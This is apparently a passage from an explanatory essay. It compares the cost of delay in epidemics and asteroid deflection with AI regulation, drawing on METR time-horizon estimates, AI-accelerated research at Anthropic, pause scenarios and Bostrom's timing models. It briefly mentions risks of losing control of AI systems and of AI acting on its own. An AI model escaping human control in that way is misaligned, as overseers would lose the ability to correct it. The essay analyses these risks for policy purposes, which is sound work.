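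Waiting helped only because astronomers kept observing, and they had limited time to do so. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how quickly the asteroid was becoming harder to observe in early 2025. By the time of the official notice, it had faded so much that only larger telescopes could measure it usefully. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week in February. Some of the world's largest telescopes made the measurements that ruled out an Earth impact, and ground-based telescopes last detected the asteroid on 23 March.

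Webb's two visits were the only chances in 2026 to measure the asteroid's position so precisely. De Wit and colleagues also calculate that if 2024 YR4 had been only about 10 metres wide, it would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025. The odds of an Earth impact were still above 1% then, and without Webb they would have stayed unresolved.

Old images can sometimes rule out an asteroid impact faster than new ones. In late 2004, the estimated probability that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2029 reached almost 3%. A few days later, astronomers ruled out that impact after finding the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery.

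### When a day matters

For an asteroid with a decade of warning, days of delay hardly matter. Under the smooth formula, each day of delay increases the required push by 0.03%, and the increase may be zero if the launch window is still far off. A few months of observation are well worth the extra push.

The people building the spacecraft can't tell in advance which days of delay will do harm. Suppose launch windows come two years apart and the spacecraft is equally likely to be ready on any day between them. A one-day slip then has about a 1 in 730 chance of making it miss a window, which would postpone the launch by two years, so the average delay to the launch is still one day. If there is no later window, the same slip has about a 1 in 730 chance of losing the last opportunity to stop the asteroid. That chance rises towards certainty as the final date approaches and the spacecraft is still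 unfinished.

Other fixed-date hazards follow a similar pattern without the launch windows. Many older computer systems store time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and on 19 January 2038 that count will exceed the largest number they can hold. If the repairs need a fixed amount of work, the number of programmers required is that work divided by the time left, so it rises with delay just as the push needed to deflect an asteroid does. In December 2026, with about eleven years left, each day's delay raises the number required by around 0.025%. The work also grows if people install new systems with the same fault in the meantime.

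## How fast AI capability is growing

AI capability has no equivalent of an epidemic's daily case count or an asteroid's arrival date, so researchers have had to build a scale for it. The best-known scale is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### Measuring a time horizon

METR has people with the relevant skills attempt a set of software and research tasks, and it uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each system's results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The system's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

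Suppose a system completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour, 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve used to estimate the horizon assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. In this example they halve, from 4:1 at one hour to 1:4 at sixteen hours. If the standard were 80% success, the same system's horizon would be one hour.

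The four hours are the time a person would need. The system might finish in ten minutes, and the figure does not mean it can work unsupervised for four hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's view that people have often misread METR's chart because its underlying measures are complicated.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

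METR's first study, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of the best available system had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR revised its test set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones (95% interval 107 to 161). For systems released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

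The AI systems were largely the same in both calculations, so most of the change came from the tasks. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while the much later GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the growth trend steeper. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new tasks, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell, and the growth rate rose by 26%.

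AI systems soon outgrew the revised task set as well. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly sixteen months of growth at the 131-day rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the revised set and estimated how long the others would take.

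METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Using these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The paper also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a day | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, systems since 2019 | 196 days | 0.35% | ×3.6 |
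| January 2026, systems since 2023 | 131 days | 0.53% | ×6.9 |
| January 2026, systems since 2024 | 89 days | 0.79% | ×17 |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | 110 days | 0.63% | ×10 |

At the latest rate, the time horizon grows by about 21% a month, roughly as much as COVID-19 infections in England grew each day in March 2020.

### Judgment and everyday work

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Companies train AI systems heavily on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for each success, so the time horizon measures AI systems on the kind of work where they have improved most. Good judgment, such as choosing a promising research direction, is harder to reward because success is vague or takes months to show.

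METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The gap may be wider still in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For the same models, he found the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best system available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the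 extrapolation had predicted.

Those extrapolations convert scores on other benchmarks into time horizons, which METR did not measure directly. The 80% standard is also hard to meet when some real tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could do a fifth of a company's tasks, no system could stay above 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could explain a very short horizon, but they explain the slow growth less easily, unless they are so common that improvement hardly shows. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that an AI system with a 24-hour horizon can take over a day's office work, but a weaker reason to doubt that such systems are improving quickly.

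### Testing for acceleration

In data covering several years, a shorter doubling time in the later part could mean that growth sped up once, that it is still speeding up, or that the tasks changed. In April 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration.

The four measures were METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, linking easy and hard ones using systems that were tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single benchmark is not enough. A poor system and a terrible one both score 0%, so their scores don't show which is better, and good systems soon reach the maximum score.

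Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff date, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This is a better test than checking which curve fits all the data most closely, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

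Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a line two to three times as steep means that the time horizon doubles in a half to a third of the time.

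If the slope changed only once, in 2024, the doubling time would be constant afterwards. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well as a single change of slope, so the test could not show whether growth was still speeding up.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Its rules allow only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their systems for those conditions. Only about a year of its results predate reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

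### Pretraining loss

Another measure, pretraining loss, does not depend on any set of tasks. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, using an enormous amount of writing and code, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Companies also express it as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that typically gives the right next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

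In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same private sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceding that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years before. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

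The break may come from OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The model it finished around March 2026 then used two years of research at once, and larger training runs followed within months. If so, loss would return to a slower decline once OpenAI had used up the backlog. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their losses cannot be compared directly.

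A faster fall in loss does not necessarily mean faster growth in what AI systems can do. One drawback of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

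The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but neither the Epoch index nor a similar METR index sped up to match. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If so, OpenAI's earlier gains came more from using long answers well and its recent ones more from better prediction, and total progress was steadier than progress in either. According to Techkoll, METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

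### When AI speeds up its own development

The doubling time of AI capability could shorten if AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, whereas an epidemic's doubling time lengthens as susceptible people run out.

Suppose the time horizon doubles in 110 days and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings then take 716 days instead of 1,100, and the eleventh takes 38. At the start, the horizon grows by 21% during a 30-day delay in responding. After ten doublings, it grows by 72% during the same delay. The percentage growth during a fixed delay therefore rises over time, whereas in a simple epidemic it stays the same.

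If these intervals kept shrinking this way, infinitely many doublings would fit into 1,100 days. Something such as a shortage of chips would slow the process first. The doubling time may also never shrink, because each improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last. It shortens only if better AI adds research effort faster than the research gets harder.

In November 2026 METR published a study of this feedback at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR had access to internal data, but the main measure it could report was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on this measure had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Overall, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.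 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the study as finding that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

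Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Cotra did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each had supplied half, and computing power kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra's range for this speedup is two to three times.

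Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so with no extra computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the ninefold estimate to about ten, because a year of faster progress has already used up the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

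Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could set off runaway progress in AI, divides this feedback loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he considers what the Anthropic study implies about each step.

He finds the strongest support for the link from better AI to more labour, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a very large rise in useful labour.

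Extra labour also seems to increase total research effort more than Davidson had thought. Some economists had argued that extra researchers, human or artificial, would achieve little without more chips for their experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in its computing power, which counts against the strict version of that view. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips could slow progress later, and some new methods may only show their value in larger training runs.

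He only slightly changes his view of how effort translates into better AI. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress for the same effort. Readers who doubt that AI did much of the extra work have to give this explanation of the speed-up more weight.

Davidson takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

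The public data also fit an explanation without feedback from AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The two companies may each have sped up once, at different times, because of large-scale reinforcement learning. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as in 2023, but they are not.

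In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that the scores fit about as well with a sudden jump at the larger Mythos models, followed by improvement 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues in its study against a jump alone, so both readings include some lasting acceleration.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a one-time boost, its scores should keep rising at about the current pace. If AI labour is the main cause, they should rise even faster, unless chips run short.

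### Disputes over the scale

The meaning of a doubling time depends on what is doubling. For infections, it is the number of people infected, while for AI time horizons it is the time a task takes a human. A task that takes a human twice as long may not be twice as hard for an AI system.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by reanalysing METR's 228 tasks, with results from 26 AI systems, and fitting the shape of the curve to the data. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

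In METR's revised figures, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or six and a half doublings. About three of those doublings came below half an hour, where doubling is easier. Growth up to that point was therefore less impressive than it looked, and the same doubling time since then represents faster improvement.

The times humans take to complete tasks are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exact, although some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and some have none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about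 four months of growth at the latest rate. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

The doubling time is steadier than the horizons because it depends on their ratios. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who finish sooner than a typical professional. If this halved the recorded length of the longest tasks, the newest systems' true horizons would be twice METR's estimates. The rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would then be seven and a half doublings instead of six and a half, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

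*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the most general objection, which applies to every measure of overall capability. It argues that benchmarks can rank AI systems but cannot show how far apart they are. The Epoch index resembles IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Loss resembles reaction time, which is related to intelligence in people but not in a straight line. A small step on such a scale could be an enormous improvement or a trivial one.

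If so, the data may not be able to show whether AI progress is accelerating. Stretching the upper part of a scale turns steady progress into acceleration without changing the order of any two systems. The agreement Epoch AI found between its index and the time horizon is then weaker evidence than it seems, because the same quirks of testing could have bent both trends in 2024.

No scale measures capability in general, but this objection is weaker against claims about particular kinds of work. Hours of human labour are a real unit, so a company that wants to know when AI systems will complete a certain month-long project can use the time-horizon trend without assuming that every doubling represents the same gain in ability. The date on which a system first completes that project does not depend on the scale.

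## What delay costs when the growing hazard is AI

One argument for regulating AI early resembles the argument for locking down early in a pandemic. The abilities of AI systems double every few months, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to respond to systems much more powerful than today's, which may look manageable.

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, used COVID-19 to argue that a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years, would probably go badly unless institutions improved. People often assume a slow takeoff would be safer than a sudden change because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that governments had all these advantages with COVID-19. They had experience of SARS, experts had warned of a coronavirus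 outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or build enough testing capacity.

Some of her readers replied that most governments acted on COVID-19 within about two months, and that a slow takeoff would give them years. An epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days doubles about 17 times in two months. AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's latest estimate, so a government that reacted to AI as quickly as it did to COVID-19 would act after only about half a doubling. But governments used emergency powers against the virus, while rules on AI have mostly come through ordinary legislation. If a law takes three years to apply, time horizons will by then have doubled ten times at that rate, growing about a thousandfold.

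In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", a reply to people who thought AI progress had stalled. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble to the early weeks of the pandemic, when public commentators lagged far behind what the growth curves implied. The philosopher Will MacAskill has used the same analogy. As *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* retells it, early news reports reassured readers that only 300 people outside China had caught the virus, when the growth rate mattered more.

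In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to a system of enormous power in the several years Congress can take to act. He welcomes policymakers' growing willingness to act but worries that their early measures are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The rules Amodei proposes would burden Anthropic, the company he runs, but they would also burden its competitors, and warnings about how powerful AI is can help to sell it. His estimate of a year is a judgment for which he gives no calculation. Still, the published growth rates make it possible to work out what a year's delay would mean.

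### Sixteen months in Europe

At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of AI models grows tenfold in a year. An epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days, as England's did in March 2020, grows as much in about 12 days, so by this measure a year's delay in responding to AI is equivalent to a delay of about 12 days then.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

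Sixteen months is about 4.4 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by about 22. If the best system could complete 24-hour tasks half the time in August 2026, the best system in December 2027 would do the same for tasks of about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. The multiple would be 5.6 at the slowest of METR's estimated growth rates, a doubling every 196 days, and 44 at the fastest, a doubling every 89 days.

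These multiples measure capability, not harm. A 22-fold longer time horizon need not make AI 22 times as dangerous, or even twice as dangerous.

The EU's postponed duties are also a poor fit for this calculation, because they concern particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with safety components in transport and surgery. The harm from an unfair hiring program depends mostly on how many people it wrongly rejects. That number grows as more employers buy the program, but it could stay the same while the time horizon grows 22-fold.

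The rules aimed at the most capable systems stayed on schedule. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The amendment also added new prohibitions, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act. The 22-fold figure would be more relevant to a sixteen-month delay in testing new models for dangerous abilities.

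### Harm at a threshold

An AI system's danger may depend on whether it can complete a particular task. A system that can do 90% of the work of designing a biological weapon may be of little use to a terrorist, while one that can do all of it could help kill millions. If so, there may be no harm for years and then a great deal at once.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears when the time horizon reaches some unknown length, which is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten doublings. At 3.6 months each, the ten doublings take three years. If the response is delayed by a year, there is a one in three chance that the ability arrives first. If it is delayed by sixteen months, the chance is 44%. Each day of delay adds the same risk, about 1 in 1,100.

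This pattern is very different from an epidemic's, where each day of delay adds more infections than the last. It is closer to the risk of missing the last launch window for an asteroid mission. The tenfold and 22-fold figures don't affect it, because only the number of doublings matters. Later days of delay would be more dangerous than earlier ones only if the doublings came faster, as they might if AI speeds up its own development.

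Under the threshold argument, therefore, most days of delay would do no harm, but delay would still be unsafe because nobody could tell in advance which day would be harmful.

Amodei's account of 2026 fits this pattern. He says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that the most capable systems pose real risks to computer security, including to banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and risks from AI systems acting on their own not long after. If there are several thresholds, a response that comes too late for one can still be in time for the next. But Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders with biological weapons, so a response may help less there than in computer security.

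### Companies that could stop

Companies' investment drives the growth of AI, and governments could order them to stop. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses several ways to slow AI development, including halting whole categories of it until researchers are confident they are safe.

The analogy between AI and an epidemic has a serious weakness. Deaths can keep rising for weeks after a lockdown begins, but an order to stop training larger models could halt the growth in capability almost at once. If governments could rely on such an order, waiting would be much less risky.

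In the earlier epidemic example, infections shrank under lockdown, so four weeks of measures could undo a week's delay. A pause in AI development, however long, would only hold capability at its current level. A government can make a company withdraw a model from sale, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Governments also need legal power before they can stop a company. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model's release if independent tests find unacceptable risks. If Congress took two years to grant that power, the time horizon would have grown about a hundredfold.

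A pause could also go wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to build AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists over a dozen ways it might. He warns that development could move to less careful countries, or into secret or military programmes. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to accept another.

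One of his scenarios closely resembles an epidemic's rebound. Suppose a government stops companies from training new models for six months, but chips and methods go on improving at the usual rate. When the pause ends, companies could quickly build the systems they would have had anyway, with time horizons about three times as long as before the pause. Like a 28-day lockdown, the pause would only postpone most of the growth, which would then arrive faster and leave people less time to adapt to each step. The pause would help if safety researchers used the six months well.

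Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium or an international ban could last much longer, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent.

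### A curve that bends

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives two reasons growth in AI capability could slow down. AI systems may need to run real experiments to keep improving, which takes longer than processing text. The trend METR measured may also not extend to physical work, since it covers mostly software tasks and companies would have to manufacture robots in large numbers.

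*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* rightly concedes that continued growth is less certain for AI than it was for COVID-19. Epidemiologists knew roughly why infections would keep doubling and what would stop them, but nobody has an equally good theory of why AI time horizons double.

People predicting a slowdown have a poor record so far. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in early 2026 that METR's trend was an S-curve about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the day their paper came out. That refutes the timing of the prediction, but the curve could still flatten later, since every S-curve looks exponential at first.

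According to the same blog post, progress would still be explosive if the main trends slowed fivefold. That may be true of the economy, but such a slowdown would greatly reduce the effect of a delay in regulation. If the time horizon doubled every 18 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow less than twofold during a sixteen-month delay, instead of 22-fold.

Uncertainty about the bend is still not a good reason to plan for the slower case. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the time horizon's expected growth over sixteen months is about 12-fold, because the faster case contributes much more to the average. Growth could also speed up, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic.

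### Help from later AI

A better argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do much of the work of making AI safe and governing it well, so work done now may be wasted. This argument has no equivalent in a short epidemic.

Suppose a safety project needs four years of a team's work, and in a year AI will make the team four times as productive. If the team starts now, it does a quarter of the project in the first year and the rest in nine months, finishing after 21 months. If it waits a year to start, it finishes after 24 months, only three months later.

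MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that early work on some problems has limited value. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery dramatically faster, more manual searching today will help only patients treated before then. They take the same view of preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to build up expertise in it.

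*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every problem except AI safety to future AI. Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. The paper also gives several reasons why other chances to act will disappear while people wait.

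Some work takes years no matter how capable the AI is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, and officials have to learn enough to judge the advice they receive. If a treaty takes four years to negotiate even with AI's help, starting a year late means finishing a year late, whereas the same delay sets the safety project back three months.

Early decisions also set precedents. Governments are settling rules on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years, so a rule written now could still apply when AI makes it far more important.

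Delay can prevent an agreement that depends on not knowing who will win. The United States and China could now each promise to share the benefits if they develop superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. The chance for such a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, and later AI cannot restore it.

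Some safety research can't be left to later AI systems, because people have to know whether they can trust those systems before handing the work over, and finding that out is itself safety research.

Bostrom is more favourable to waiting. Until highly capable systems exist, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which findings will still apply. Once they have a highly capable system, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still good progress. If he is right, a month of safety work then would achieve much more than a month now. But companies would have to hold back a finished system during that time, which they are unlikely to do unless someone has arranged it beforehand.

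### Rules written too soon

Amodei himself once made a case for waiting. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei thought detailed laws written then would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers.

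He cites as evidence Anthropic's own safety policy, which set requirements for future models. He writes that such lists are very likely to put 95% of the effort into requirements that matter little and to miss some of the biggest risks. The 95% is an illustration, and a regulated company has an obvious reason to find such rules wasteful. But Anthropic wrote these rules voluntarily and could change them, which is much harder to do with a law.

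The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control. Epidemics pose a milder version of this problem. In March 2020, officials did not know exactly how the virus that causes COVID-19 spread, but they knew that fewer contacts would slow it. No measure works as reliably against every danger from AI, except perhaps stopping development.

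Amodei first asked for transparency. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois as part of an effort to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation, with mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. He still opposes stricter rules before new dangers appear, but says governments should prepare to tighten the rules quickly when they do.

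Transparency may not have been the best available policy in 2024. Amodei now says that policymakers are behind, and part of the reason is that companies like his argued for modest measures. He replies that there was little political support for anything stronger. That is plausible, but it does not explain why governments could not have created a testing agency earlier, with the authority to decide what to test for as evidence came in.

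The EU's experience supports the worry about early rules in one respect. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the postponement was meant to give policymakers more time to write the standards, tools and guidelines that businesses need to comply. The EU had passed the duties before this material was ready, so legislating early did not bring early protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules were excessive from the start and that the EU has only delayed them instead of fixing them.

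Governments could respond sooner by agreeing in advance on a sign that would trigger action. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A trigger avoids months of argument about whether the situation is serious enough, but only if someone outside the AI companies can measure it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show how difficult outside measurement is.

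### The benefits that delay postpones

Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it can do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could eventually cure most diseases and reverse ageing. If it could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, each day's delay would mean 170,000 more deaths. The total would rise by the same amount with each day of delay, unlike the toll of a growing epidemic.

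His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it immediately. People alive today live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone. Building it raises average life expectancy if 1,400 times the chance of survival is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

A second model asks how long to wait if safety work makes the launch less dangerous every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than roughly the share of people who would die that year. For an initial extinction risk of 20%, his formula gives these waiting times:

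| Reduction in risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction takes the risk from 20% to 18% in the first year. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast.

These results depend on a death rate that seems too high. The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, or an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are decades from the age at which death becomes likely, so a short wait is much less dangerous for them than the model implies. With the lower rate, the formula's best wait in the 10% row rises from 8 months to about 11 years.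 That is a little too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but the case for hurrying is still much weaker.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today, when most people also care about future generations. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. He suspects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of extinction.

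Bostrom says that this analysis leaves out future generations and does not imply any particular policy. He summarises his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Even on this view, which is among the least favourable to slowing AI down, someone needs the power to make companies pause.

### What can wait

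The objections affect some responses much more than others. The table orders the responses roughly by how much a year's delay matters, starting with the most urgent.

| Response | Effect of a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Agreements to share power or benefits | They may become impossible once a winner emerges |
| Legal power to test and block models | The first dangerous system may arrive before anyone can stop it |
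| Records of AI abilities and incidents | Evidence that nobody collects may be lost for good |
| Treaties and training for officials | Both finish about a year later |
| Safety research that AI can speed up | It finishes somewhat later, and with less human labour |
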